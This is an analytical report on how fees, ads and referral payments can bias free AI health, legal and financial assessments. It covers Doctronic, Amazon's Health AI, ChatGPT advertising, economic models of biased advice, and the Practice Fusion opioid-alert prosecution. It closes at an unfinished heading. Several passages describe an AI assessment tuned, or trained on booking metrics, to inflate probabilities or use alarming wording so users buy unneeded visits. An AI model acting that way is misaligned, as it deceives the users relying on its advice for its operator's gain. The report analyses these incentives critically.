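# Incentive conflicts when a free AI assessment routes users toward paid human services

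## Free assessments that lead to paid human help: who runs them and how they earn

Some companies give a free AI judgement of a medical, legal, tax or money problem and earn their income when the user goes on to pay a human professional. In this report, a free assessment is a judgement of this kind, and the operator is the company or public body that runs it and decides how to set it up. A referral is the system's advice to see a professional, whether or not the operator earns from it. A conversion is a user who then becomes a paying client of the human service.

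This conflict of interest predates AI. A mechanic who inspects a car for free and then sells the repair has a reason to find a fault. Economists call repairs, dental work and legal advice credence goods, meaning that buyers cannot judge whether they need them, often even after buying them. When AI does the free assessment, one system may make the first judgement for millions of people, and its operator can change the settings for all of them in an afternoon.

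### Doctronic and Amazon's Health AI

Doctronic, a US telehealth company, has a free chatbot that lets users describe their symptoms, ask unlimited questions and get a treatment plan. The company also offers a video visit with a licensed doctor in under 30 minutes, for $39 or through the user's insurance. The doctor already has the history from the chat. Users can instead take the assessment to their own doctor, in which case Doctronic receives no payment for it.

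Doctronic promises in its online price list, *Quality Care in Seconds, Pricing That Makes Sense*, that the AI consultation will stay free "forever". It lists prescriptions, lab orders and specialised care as the occasions for the paid step. The boundary between the free and paid parts can move. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, that Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions in Utah with no doctor involved, which no other US state had allowed before, and that Utah's medical board wants the pilot halted.

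Amazon's version gives users more ways to spend money. Its Health AI, a chatbot that can also book appointments and request prescription renewals, launched in January 2026 for members of One Medical, Amazon's primary care company. Amazon then opened it to all US customers, free and without a membership. Under Amazon's terms, a user who needs a clinician can have a visit by text message with a One Medical provider for $29, with follow-up messages for 14 days. Members of Prime, Amazon's subscription programme, get up to five of these visits free as an introductory offer, for more than 30 conditions, including urinary infections, hair loss and anti-aging skin care. A video visit costs $49, according to Amazon's pay-per-visit page. *Amazon One Medical Expands On-Demand GLP-1 Care to 48 States* (Pennic, 2026) reports that weight-management visits cost more, at $39 by chat and $59 by video, and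 that Amazon Pharmacy can deliver the drugs the same day. Health AI will also recommend products from Amazon's shop if the user asks for them.

Doctronic advertises instant diagnosis from the AI alone, while Amazon states that Health AI is not intended for diagnosis or treatment without a care provider's support. Amazon's position is more cautious, and it also puts a One Medical clinician between the user and a diagnosis.

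Amazon's virtual visits nearly tripled year over year in the first quarter of 2026, and more than half now start through Health AI, its chat assistant, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Fills the Prescription ChatGPT Can’t* (2026). That makes the assessment the main entrance to the paid service. These figures don't measure how many of the visits people needed, and free visits for Prime members would have raised the count under any referral policy.

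### What income can change in an assessment

Income can shape when the system refers, how likely it makes a problem look, and how it words the result.

The system refers a person to a professional when the estimated chance that they need one is above a set level, called the referral threshold. If a hundred people have the same sore throat and eight of them need a prescription, the system might estimate an 8% chance for each person. With a threshold of 10%, it tells all hundred to rest at home. If the operator lowers the threshold to 5%, it tells all hundred to see a doctor, though neither their symptoms nor the system's medical knowledge has changed. The higher threshold misses the eight people who needed help (under-referral, or under-triage in medicine), while the lower one sends ninety-two people who didn't (over-referral, or over-triage). The right threshold depends on how bad a missed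 case is compared with an unnecessary visit, and a fee per visit adds a consideration unrelated to the patient.

Real services have a threshold for referring users to a human, even when they don't publish it. Amazon describes a safety rule under which Health AI directs users to a human provider whenever it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation. The rule is sensible, but Amazon does not state how uncertain Health AI must be to trigger it, and that threshold determines how many people the rule sends to One Medical.

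A system is calibrated when its stated chances match what happens; for example, about one in five of the cases to which it gives a 20% chance should turn out to be real. Suppose a tax assistant gives people who sold a few shares a 30% chance of an error that a professional would catch, but only 10% of their returns contain one. Even if its threshold for referring people is reasonable, the assistant will send too many of them to a tax preparer because its estimate is too high. Users who decide for themselves will overspend for the same reason.

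Framing is the wording, order and emphasis used to present a result, without changing the facts. A tenant in a deposit dispute might read that three in four people in this position get their money back by sending a letter, or that one in four loses the deposit and a lawyer can protect the claim. Both versions are accurate, so fact-checking would find no error in either, but the second will probably sell more legal advice.

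An operator that tests two wordings and keeps the one that leads more users to book will drift toward the more alarming version, even if nobody plans it. Prices and terms show that Doctronic and Amazon would gain from such drift, but not that it has happened at either company. A low threshold for referral also has an innocent explanation, because a careful clinician worried about missed infections would choose one too. For an operator that earns by the visit, the cautious threshold and the profitable one are much the same.

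### How operators earn, and the direction of each arrangement

An operator that sells visits with its own clinicians, as Doctronic does at $39 and Amazon at $29, earns more by referring more users. This gives it an incentive to over-refer. Customers who notice waste would normally leave, but a medical visit is a credence good, meaning that patients often can't tell whether they needed it, even afterward. Amazon's incentive is different for the five visits it offers free. Each uses a clinician's time and brings in no fee, so on that visit alone Amazon would do better not to refer. It may still gain later if the patient fills a prescription at Amazon Pharmacy or gets into the habit of using its services. Andrew Diamond, One Medical's chief medical officer, acknowledged the interest in attracting patients in Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website*, saying he wanted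 a larger audience for the tool "especially if it helps people discover" One Medical's care.

A referral fee works similarly, except that an outside professional pays it. In September 2026, Zocdoc, a US service for booking doctors, began letting patients book doctors on its network inside Google's Gemini chatbot and Amazon's Health AI. The doctor pays nothing when an existing patient books or when someone searches for that doctor by name, but pays a one-time fee when Zocdoc brings in a new patient (Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable*). The fee therefore applies to people who have not yet chosen a doctor, who are also the most likely to rely on the chatbot's advice. Under the earlier terms in Zocdoc's *Care Access Network Bookings*, doctors paid nothing for any booking through search engines and insurers' directories, but paid for new patients from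 review sites such as Yelp. Zocdoc tells doctors that standard booking fees apply when patients discover them on Gemini, so it prices the chatbot like a review site. Zocdoc's announcement mentions no payment to Google. If Google gets none, the company that earns from the booking is not the one whose system gives the advice, and the conflict is weaker.

Some operators sell the user's details as a lead. SmartAsset, a US company, uses a free questionnaire to match savers to financial advisers and charges the advisers for the introductions. The questionnaire is simpler than a language model, but the same arrangement would work with one. A lead seller is paid before anyone knows whether the user needed an adviser, so it has an incentive to refer anyone whose details a buyer will accept.

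Selling memberships gives a provider a reason to encourage care before a user joins and to limit it afterwards. One Medical charges $199 a year, or $99 for Prime members, which includes virtual care at any hour. A user is more likely to join if the assessment suggests a need for regular attention. After the user has paid, each further virtual visit costs the provider money.

Capitation, a fixed payment per person covered, has only the second of those effects. Doctronic also sells this kind of plan. Employers pay a monthly fee per employee for unlimited access to the AI and to human doctors, and the company advertises lower costs per member and fewer visits to urgent care and emergency rooms. A doctor's visit for a sore throat therefore earns Doctronic $39 when the patient comes through the public website, but takes up a doctor's time for no extra fee when the patient comes through an employer.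 The risk in the employer plan is under-referral, which is harder to notice because a patient who hears that nothing is wrong rarely asks for a second opinion.

A publicly funded service doesn't profit from referrals, but it still has a limited budget. England's National Health Service runs 111 online, a free, tax-funded symptom questionnaire. Because the health service pays for the appointments that follow, it has a reason to send fewer people to them, though the blame it takes for missed emergencies is a reason to send more.

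In tax, law and investing, how professionals charge also affects which users are worth referring. Intuit sells TurboTax software and charges more for help from a human tax expert, so a return that looks complicated is an opportunity to sell the upgrade. Investment advisers commonly charge a percentage of the client's savings every year, and US personal injury lawyers usually take a share of the compensation. An operator that depends on either kind of fee has good reason to refer someone with a large portfolio or claim, but very little reason to refer a tenant who has lost $900, even if that tenant badly needs a lawyer.

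The remaining arrangement is sponsor payment, in which a professional or institution pays to appear beside the assessment. It has become an issue mainly because of the general chatbots.

### General chatbots in December 2026

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, they ran in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI shows the ads to users of the Free plan and the cheap Go plan, and picks them by the topic of the current conversation (Pogorelec, 2026, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*).

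OpenAI has loosened its advertising rules on health, law and money. According to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026), in April the company stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. Under the November 20 version, US advertisers eligible for approval include hospitals and urgent care, medical testing, financial planning, brokerages and personal loans. Licensed US lawyers have also been able to advertise since August, for work that includes immigration and personal injury. Credit repair and debt settlement ads remain banned. Advertisers that refer users to other businesses must disclose this before collecting users' personal information.

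OpenAI still keeps ads away from conversations it considers sensitive, including those about a sensitive health condition of the user or a relative, urgent legal jeopardy, and serious financial hardship. On its help page, OpenAI gives a broader rule, that ads cannot appear near personal health at all. The two statements are hard to reconcile in ordinary cases. Ads can presumably appear near a question about the price of a blood test but not near one about a new cancer diagnosis, while a question about whether to see someone for a sore throat could be treated either way. OpenAI's systems decide from the content and context of the chat.

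The best available count comes from SE Ranking, a marketing software company that sells ad tracking. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States in July 2026 and got an ad on 28.69% of those it classed as healthcare. The prompts were similar to shopping queries, and SE Ranking did not publish them, so the figure doesn't measure how often a worried person describing symptoms sees a clinic's ad.

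*WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports that WebMD Ignite, which runs marketing for health systems, announced in November that it was placing ChatGPT ad campaigns for them, beginning with a cardiology programme for an academic medical centre. OpenAI labels the ads, separates them from the answers and does not show advertisers the chats. Its policy is that ads have no influence on what the model writes. If that separation holds, a hospital pays for a place beside the assessment without changing the threshold for referral, the stated chances or the framing. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI on this or test it themselves.

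Google refers Gemini users to partners and is preparing advertising. Besides Zocdoc, which connects users with doctors, the app's partners include the credit bureau Experian, according to *Gemini gains 14 third-party apps including Experian and Adobe* (Rijo, 2026). Google has tested ads in its search engine's AI Mode. For the Gemini app, the evidence so far is a Google DeepMind job listing for an engineering director to build ads that draw on several messages in a chat, according to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026).

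In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic rules out advertising, including sponsored links, advertiser influence on answers and product placement that users did not ask for, but leaves itself room to revisit the decision openly. Its example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one funded by ads must also consider whether there is something to sell. Anthropic also argues that even clearly separate ads give a company reason to prolong conversations, and that advertising tends to spread once revenue targets depend on it. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts and competes with OpenAI, so the argument is also good marketing. Still, OpenAI's changelog since March is reasonably consistent with the prediction that advertising spreads.

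### The case for the model

Many people who use a free assessment would otherwise get advice late or not at all. Patients in US metropolitan areas wait 23.5 days on average for a nonurgent physical with a family doctor, according to a 2025 survey cited in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026). Doctronic says its average wait for a human doctor is 15 minutes. In a 2026 survey by the health research organisation KFF, cited by Pennic, 32% of US adults said they had asked a chatbot about health in the past year, so there is demand for such advice even when no clinic is responsible for it.

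A connection to paid help can be an advantage for users. A chatbot with no clinicians has nothing more to offer after telling a user to see a doctor, while One Medical's provider can prescribe and, if the patient agrees, receive a summary of the conversation. Diamond told Fierce Healthcare that patients choose whether to share the summary because some people tell the AI things they would not raise with their own doctor. He also said that many users' needs were met without a physician. If the company's own account is right, people who pay for visits also support free advice for a larger number who never pay, and a rule that separated the free service from paid visits might end the free service.

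How much over-referral this would justify depends on the user. Someone who would otherwise get no advice can still benefit from a system that refers too readily, because a needless $39 visit does much less harm than an infection nobody examines. A person with a regular doctor and decent insurance gains less from the free chat and has more to lose from a bad referral, since it may replace a doctor who knows them with one who has just read a summary.

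## Economic theory: how a fee per referral changes thresholds, probabilities and wording

Economists have modelled conflicts of interest in advice since the 1970s, mostly for mechanics, doctors and financial brokers. Their models show which way a fee pushes an assessment and give some idea of how far. They are not evidence that any company has let a fee influence its assessments.

### The user's threshold and the operator's

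Suppose a visit to a professional leaves a user who needs it better off by B dollars, after all costs, and leaves a user who doesn't need it worse off by C dollars in money, time and worry. If the chance of needing the visit is p, it is worth p × B − (1 − p) × C on average. That is positive when

p > C / (B + C).

With B = $200 and C = $50, an assessment that served only the user would have a referral threshold of 0.20. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applied this kind of reasoning to doctors' decisions and derived two thresholds, one for ordering a test and a higher one for treating without a test.

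Now let the operator earn a margin m on each visit and put a weight w on the user's welfare, where w = 1 means that a dollar of the user's counts as much as a dollar of its own. The operator gains from a referral when w × (pB − (1 − p)C) + m is positive, which puts its threshold at

C / (B + C) − m / (w × (B + C)).

With a margin of $20 and w = 1, the threshold drops by 0.08, from 0.20 to 0.12. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 users lie between those two values, with an average 0.16 chance of needing a visit, and all of them follow the advice. The 240 users who need the extra visit gain $48,000 in total and the 1,260 who don't need it lose $63,000, so users as a group lose $15,000 in expectation. The operator gains $30,000.

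The operator gains more than the users lose because part of their loss is its margin. At w = 1, a threshold of 0.12 maximizes the combined benefit to users and the operator. Users can still object, because they asked what was good for them and the answer also counted what was good for the clinic. At lower values of w, the combined benefit falls too. The threshold is 0.04 at w = 0.5, and at w = 0.4 or below the operator does best by referring everybody.

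B + C is the value of a needed visit before its costs, so a given margin shifts the threshold more when the problem is minor. For possible heart trouble, where a needed visit might be worth $20,000, a $20 margin moves the threshold by only a tenth of a percentage point. A fee per visit should therefore distort advice about sore throats much more than advice about chest pain. The effect could still be strong in serious legal matters, where a law firm may stand to earn thousands of dollars from a case.

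Capitation reverses the sign. If each visit costs the operator $30 and brings in nothing, the threshold rises by 0.12, to 0.32. A user with a 30% chance of needing help then hears that they can stay at home, although a visit would be worth $25 to them on average. (A prepaid visit is also cheaper for the user, which lowers the user's own threshold, but the gap of 12 points stays the same because B + C does not change.)

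### Calibrated probabilities that still sell

Making the system state honest probabilities and letting users decide is not enough. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows why with the example of a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. In the example, 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report the results in full. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

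The same arithmetic applies to a free assessment. Suppose that 20% of users need help, that the system can tell who they are, and that users pay for a visit only if the stated chance that they need help is at least 50%. If the system flagged only those who need help, the seller would sell visits to 20% of users. The seller can double that to 40% by having the system also flag a quarter of everyone else. Half of the flagged users would need help, so the stated chance of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, as would the 0% stated for everyone else. The system would never miss a real case, so its safety record would look excellent.

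Users as a group gain nothing from the seller's flag, though. If users require a 50% chance that they need help before they book a visit, the benefit of a needed visit (B) equals the cost of an unneeded one (C), say $100 each. Among 10,000 such users, flagging only the 2,000 who need help would be worth $200,000. The seller's flag also sends 2,000 users on unneeded visits, which cost them $200,000 and cancel that benefit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a general version of this result: someone who remains uncertain after the best-designed persuasion is exactly indifferent between two actions.

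The result assumes that the sender fixes the rule in advance, that the receiver knows the rule, and that the sender cannot alter its output. An AI model fits the first assumption better than a salesperson does, because the operator sets it up once and it then applies the same rule to every user. The second assumption fails because users of a free assessment do not know how the operator chose whom to flag.

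Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, drop that condition. Their decision-maker knows nothing about the expert's method and only compares past forecasts with what happened. In one example, each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, rainy or dry. A truthful forecaster gives the chance of rain as 80% or 20%. A forecaster who blurs these to 60% or 40% also passes the test, because it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. A forecaster who says 100% or 0% fails. Jain and Perchet prove that if the penalty for failing the test is large enough, the expert can still earn as much in the long run as Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender. If a regulator required only calibration, the seller could still use the flag that benefits it most.

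Their decision-maker finds out every day whether it rained. A person with a sore throat gets one forecast and may never learn whether the visit was necessary, so only somebody with the records of thousands of cases could run the test. That person would also have to check how much of its information the system left out of its forecasts, which the stated probabilities alone can't show.

Real tests of calibration also allow some error, which the seller can exploit. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) derives the best predictor for a self-interested designer who is allowed a fixed average error. When the designer's gain depends only on the prediction, the best predictor overstates high chances, understates low ones and stays accurate in between. In the example with the flag, an allowance of two percentage points lets the seller flag 44% of users instead of 40%. The system still tells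 flagged users 50%, although the true share among them is about 45%. Feng and Tang assume that users take the prediction at face value, which is a strong assumption for a wary investor but perhaps not for a worried patient.

### Vague words and alarming words

Many assessments give only a phrase such as "probably minor" or "worth getting checked" instead of a number. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives a reason why an adviser with a stake in the decision would stay vague. The adviser in its model knows something the listener doesn't, wants a slightly different action from the one the listener would choose, and can say anything without penalty. Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender, this adviser makes no commitment in advance, a difference that Frechette (2017) uses to sort models of communication. The listener knows about the bias and can't rely on precise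 statements, because the adviser would always exaggerate them, so the adviser can credibly report only a broad range in which the truth lies.

In the textbook version, the true chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the operator would like users to act as if it were 10 points higher. The operator can then credibly send at most two distinct messages. "Probably minor" covers everything below 30%, and a sensible user takes it to mean about 15%. "Worth getting checked" covers the rest and means about 65%. At a true chance of exactly 30%, the operator would like the user to believe 40%, which is halfway between 15% and 65%, so it has no reason to send the wrong message on either side of the 30% line. If the bias reaches 25 points, no message carries any information. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, advice becomes more informative as the two parties'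 interests come closer.

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models senders who face a penalty for exaggerating. They exaggerate anyway, and rational receivers discount what they say. The exaggeration would do little harm if everyone knew that "see a doctor soon" meant "see a doctor if you like". It harms people who don't know to discount the advice, presumably first-time users.

None of these models can account for framing in the strict sense, because a perfectly rational reader draws the same conclusion from any two wordings with the same content. Framing matters only to the extent that people are not perfectly rational. Suppose a more alarming text leads users to pay once the stated chance reaches 40% instead of 50%, although their actual interests haven't changed. The seller's most profitable flag then covers half of all users and is still calibrated. Of 10,000 users,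 5,000 pay for a visit, 2,000 of whom need it, and the group ends up $100,000 worse off than with no assessment. How far wording actually moves people has to be measured in experiments on users.

### Buyers who cannot judge what they bought

Economists already distinguished goods that a buyer can inspect in the shop, such as a coat, from goods that a buyer can judge only by using them, such as wine. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third category, credence goods.

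*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) puts many earlier models into one framework. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive treatment fixes either. Three of the four combinations of problem and treatment leave the customer satisfied, including the one in which a customer with a minor problem pays for the expensive treatment. Only a customer with a major problem who gets the cheap treatment finds out that something went wrong.

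Dulleck and Kerschbamer's main result is that experts behave honestly if all customers are alike, if customers must stay with the expert who diagnosed them, and if either customers can verify which treatment they got or the law punishes experts for doing too little. When customers can verify the treatment but have no such legal protection, equal markups keep the expert honest, because an expert who earns the same markup on both treatments has no reason to recommend the wrong one. Customers infer from the price list which treatment an expert would rather sell, and they avoid experts with unequal markups. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) likewise finds that honest markets can exist because customers infer sellers' incentives from prices and market shares.

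A free assessment fails the equal-markup condition because the operator earns nothing when it tells a user to rest and $20 when it sells a visit. Customers who reasoned as Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume would expect the assessment to recommend a visit every time, and would ignore its advice. An operator that charged $20 for the assessment and sold visits at cost would earn the same whatever it recommended, but it would have trouble attracting users while competitors' assessments were free.

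The other conditions fit free assessments unevenly. Users don't have to stay with the operator, since they can take the result to their own doctor, as Doctronic allows, or put the same question to another chatbot in a minute. Easy second opinions ought to limit over-referral, unless the second chatbot's operator also sells visits. Users also differ, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer show how a seller without competitors could exploit that. The seller offers a careful diagnosis at a price that attracts people whose problem is probably minor, and sells everyone else the expensive treatment at a bargain price without a serious diagnosis. An operator with a careful paid tier and a free tier that refers almost everyone would look rather similar.

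Some evidence suggests that knowledge protects the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. This fits the theory, but doctors and their relatives may also differ from other people in their health or their willingness to have surgery. Field experiments with human professionals give better evidence.

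### Commissions from a third party

When an outside professional pays for the referral, the adviser doesn't sell the service. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, study an adviser who recommends one of two products, A or B, and receives a commission from whichever firm makes the sale. The adviser has a private estimate of the chance that A suits the customer better, and values a suitable sale by an amount w. The adviser recommends A when that chance exceeds

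1/2 − (commission on A − commission on B) / 2w.

This has the same form as the operator's threshold for a referral, with the difference between the two commissions in place of the margin. Inderst and Ottaviani give three sources for w: a fine for unsuitable sales, the fear of losing future business, and professional concern for the customer.

In Inderst and Ottaviani's main model, if the two firms are equally efficient, competition drives their commissions to the same level and the bias disappears, however large the payments. Similarly, a booking fee gives a chatbot no reason to favor either of two dermatologists who pay the same amount. But this result doesn't cover whether the chatbot recommends a dermatologist at all, since it earns no commission when the user doesn't book. The model leaves out that choice because its adviser always prefers some sale to none.

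In a model by Pauly (1979), a general practitioner receives a share of the specialist's fee, and patients accept referrals up to a fixed limit. If that limit is too high, the practitioner refers too many patients. But the payments also help direct patients to cheaper and more efficient specialists, who can afford to pay more for referrals. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* reports Ottaviani's conclusion that competition through commissions "adds efficiency".

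In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, forcing advisers to disclose their commissions makes the outcome worse if they already care a great deal about suitability and helps if they care little. Disclosure reduces the commissions that all firms pay, but it reduces those of the more efficient firm most, and that firm loses customers.

The analysis so far assumes that customers understand the adviser has a financial interest. In *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2010), Inderst and Ottaviani add customers who don't. Firms respond by charging nothing for advice, raising the price of the product and paying the adviser a higher commission. A free AI assessment is priced in much the same way, with free advice and income from the paid service that follows. But an operator would also charge wary users nothing, because answering one more question costs it very little, so the zero price alone doesn't show that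 users are naive. In the published version (2012), commissions can even benefit wary customers by giving the adviser a reason to find out which product suits them. In a set of slides, Inderst suggests that a general warning could make naive customers aware of the adviser's interest, and adds that firms would have no incentive to give one.

### Bias that nobody intended

The models so far have somebody who chooses the biased rule. A company can also drift into it through ordinary product work.

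Companies can compare wordings in an A/B test, which shows each version to randomly chosen users. If 6.0% of 50,000 people book a visit after seeing a calm wording of their result, and 6.6% of another 50,000 book after seeing a more worrying one, the worrying version produces 300 more bookings, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. If the people behind those extra bookings had an average 10% chance of needing the visit, about 270 of them did not need it. At the earlier values of B and C, users lost $7,500 and the operator gained $6,000. If their average chance was 40%, the same 300 bookings made users $15,000 better off, perhaps because the new wording led people who had been ignoring an infection to book.

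The booking rate is the same whether the winning version helped people or frightened them, so the team running the test cannot use it to tell which happened. The team would need to know which visits were necessary, but that information comes late or never, and the next test begins without it. Ten tests in a row that each raise bookings by 3% would take the rate from 6% to about 8%, even if everyone involved had only improved the text.

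Training can have the same effect inside the model. Developers often adjust a language model by rewarding answers that score well on some measure. If that measure is paid bookings alone, the training corresponds to w = 0 in the threshold formula, and the only limit on referrals is that users stop believing a system that refers everyone. If developers combine bookings with users' ratings, they are choosing a value of w, though they probably don't think of it that way.

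Adding ratings only partly helps, because patients will give a low rating for a missed infection but hardly ever for an unnecessary appointment. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's terms, the patient who made an unneeded visit is a satisfied customer. The doctor said that everything was fine, and the patient went home relieved and gave five stars.

Training data can bias the probabilities a system gives. To calibrate the system, an operator needs cases with known outcomes, and its own clinic's records are the easiest to get. If the clinic's doctors find something to treat in 30% of sore throats and an independent panel would find it in 10%, a system trained on the clinic's records will learn to output 30%. It will pass any calibration test that uses the same records.

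Feng and Tang make a related suggestion about machine learning in general. They explain the finding that neural networks tend to be overconfident by treating a network's training objective as if it were a designer's self-interest. On that reading, a network trained on sales would skew its probabilities much as a self-interested seller would, even if nobody intended it to. This is an analogy with some mathematics behind it, and experiments on language models test the idea more directly.

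### What holds the bias back

An operator that wants its users to return has a reason to avoid dissatisfying them. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett, 2026) gives a simple example of a shopping site that can list an expensive pair of headphones above a cheaper one. The site earns a commission when the expensive pair comes first and suffers a loss when the user is dissatisfied. It follows the user's wishes only if the loss is larger than the commission.

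Headphone buyers can see the prices, but a patient may not realise that a doctor's visit was pointless, and the operator risks losing future business only if the patient does. If a user is worth $200 in future profit, and recognising a pointless visit makes the user 10 percentage points more likely to leave, the expected loss to the operator is $20. With the earlier figures, that brings the threshold back from 0.12 to about 0.19, close to the 0.20 that serves users. If only one user in ten realises, the average loss is $2 and the threshold stays near 0.13. Repeat custom can therefore largely keep an operator honest when users recognise pointless visits, but it does very little for credence goods. It should work better for an employer that buys access for 5,000 staff, because the employer can count the visits and compare them with last year's.

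Liability pushes operators only toward more referrals, because courts and regulators hear about patients whom a system sent home with appendicitis but seldom about those it sent to a doctor with indigestion. Suppose each missed case costs the operator $100 in expected claims. Under capitation, this lowers the referral threshold from 0.32 to 0.23, which is a useful correction. For an operator that earns $20 per visit, it lowers the threshold from 0.12 to 0.09, which makes over-referral worse. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's framework, liability likewise prevents undertreatment but not overtreatment.

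Limited staff can weaken the incentive to over-refer. If every doctor is busy until tomorrow, one more referral only displaces another paying patient, so it adds almost no margin and the operator's threshold returns to 0.20. The incentive comes back whenever doctors are idle. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, Darby and Karni already made this distinction and discussed unneeded treatment for the case in which sellers have spare capacity. With an AI system, the threshold could follow the clinic's schedule from hour to hour, either because somebody programmed it to or because tuning for profit led to it. Outsiders could look for this by checking whether identical symptoms lead to more referrals when more doctors are free, since a patient's chance of having an infection doesn't depend on the number of free doctors. The symptoms would have to be identical because more urgent patients come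 at certain hours.

This last limit applies only when a human provides the paid service. In Utah, for example, the number of prescriptions that Doctronic's chatbot can renew no longer depends on the company's staff.

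## Court and regulator records of software tuned for revenue

Companies rarely disclose that they let revenue influence their software. Prosecutors and regulators can demand internal emails, contracts and sales forecasts, so their files are a good place to look for the behavior the economic models predict. The best-documented cases involve software much simpler than a chatbot.

### Practice Fusion's pain alert

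Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records. Tens of thousands of health care providers used it. The company earned part of its income from drug companies, which paid for clinical decision support alerts. These messages appear on the doctor's screen during a visit and suggest a test, an assessment or a note to complete.

In January 2020, Practice Fusion admitted that it had taken money from an opioid maker to design an alert that would raise the maker's sales. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true and promised not to contradict if the case went to court, identifies the opioid maker only as Pharma Co. X. Pharma Co. X sold extended-release opioids, which were more dangerous than immediate-release opioids and earned it more money.

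In talks that began in 2013, Practice Fusion and Pharma Co. X first discussed using the software to screen patients for their suitability for long-term opioid treatment, including a check for past substance abuse. Such a screen would have steered some patients away from the drug. The companies dropped it and developed an alert to increase sales. By 2015, Pharma Co. X was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion proposed targeting patients who had never taken opioids and those on immediate-release ones.

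A Practice Fusion sales employee estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The company estimated the return at 5.8 to 7.8 times what Pharma Co. X would spend. The employee told colleagues to keep this out of the written proposal: "We'll walk the client through the ROI" (return on investment). Under the March 2016 contract, Pharma Co. X paid $959,700, of which $815,100 was for work on the alert and $144,600 was for an analysis of past records. In the same contract, the companies promised to follow national guidelines and not to encourage use of Pharma Co. X's products.

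Practice Fusion's clinical staff worked on the alert with Pharma Co. X's director of online marketing. The marketing director and the sales employee then proposed changes to the draft that would make prescriptions more likely. In January 2016, the marketing director asked for a checkbox for doctors to record that they had started an extended-release opioid, expecting it to prompt them to think again about changing the treatment. The sales employee added extended-release opioids to the next draft as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience in treating pain, approved the change.

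The finished version went live in July 2016 and had three parts. The first encouraged doctors to record a pain score from zero to ten. The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire for patients who had been diagnosed with chronic pain or had scored four or more at least twice in three months. The third called for a treatment plan for patients who had scored four or more twice within four months, or who had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire. Doctors filled in the plan from a menu of nine options, including physical therapy, ordinary painkillers, referral to a pain specialist, and both kinds of opioids.

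The trigger for the treatment plan worked much like a referral threshold, but it wasn't especially low. The official quality measure attached to the contract called for a plan after any positive pain assessment, while the alert fired only for repeated or chronic pain. Someone who compared only the trigger with the official measure would have found it stricter than required.

The menu helped Pharma Co. X more, because it gave extended-release opioids equal standing with every other option, even for patients whose pain was not severe or who had never taken an opioid. Staff at both companies had read new guidelines in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain and, if they did use opioids, to start with the immediate-release kind.

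By spring 2019, the alert had fired more than 230 million times. At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told Pharma Co. X that doctors were generally shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. It also reported that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterward, the worst result among the treatments it compared, though doctors may have given these drugs to the hardest cases. At that meeting, a lawyer for Pharma Co. X considered pausing the program, but the program continued.

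Practice Fusion's admissions establish the alert's purpose and who shaped it, but the evidence of its effect is weaker. Prosecutors wrote, and the company accepted, that the alert led to additional prescriptions. The supporting evidence is that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who didn't. But patients' pain triggered two of the alert's three parts, so doctors who treated a lot of pain would have seen more alerts and probably prescribed more opioids anyway. The return of 5.8 to 7.8 times cost was a sales forecast, and there is no record of anyone checking it afterward.

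According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion agreed to pay over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and claims that the company had misrepresented what its software could do, so the total isn't for the pain alert alone. Prosecutors alleged that drug companies helped set the criteria for alerts and in some cases drafted the text, but Practice Fusion made no admission about those thirteen. Under the criminal agreement, an independent organization had to approve any future sponsored alert before the company could use it.

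In April 2014, a Practice Fusion employee warned a colleague that using a sponsor's money to influence clinical decisions had legal implications that a marketing banner did not. The company could already sell banner ads legally, but it still sold influence over clinical decisions, which was more valuable. OpenAI's policy of separating ads from ChatGPT's answers rests on much the same distinction.

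### WebMD's depression test

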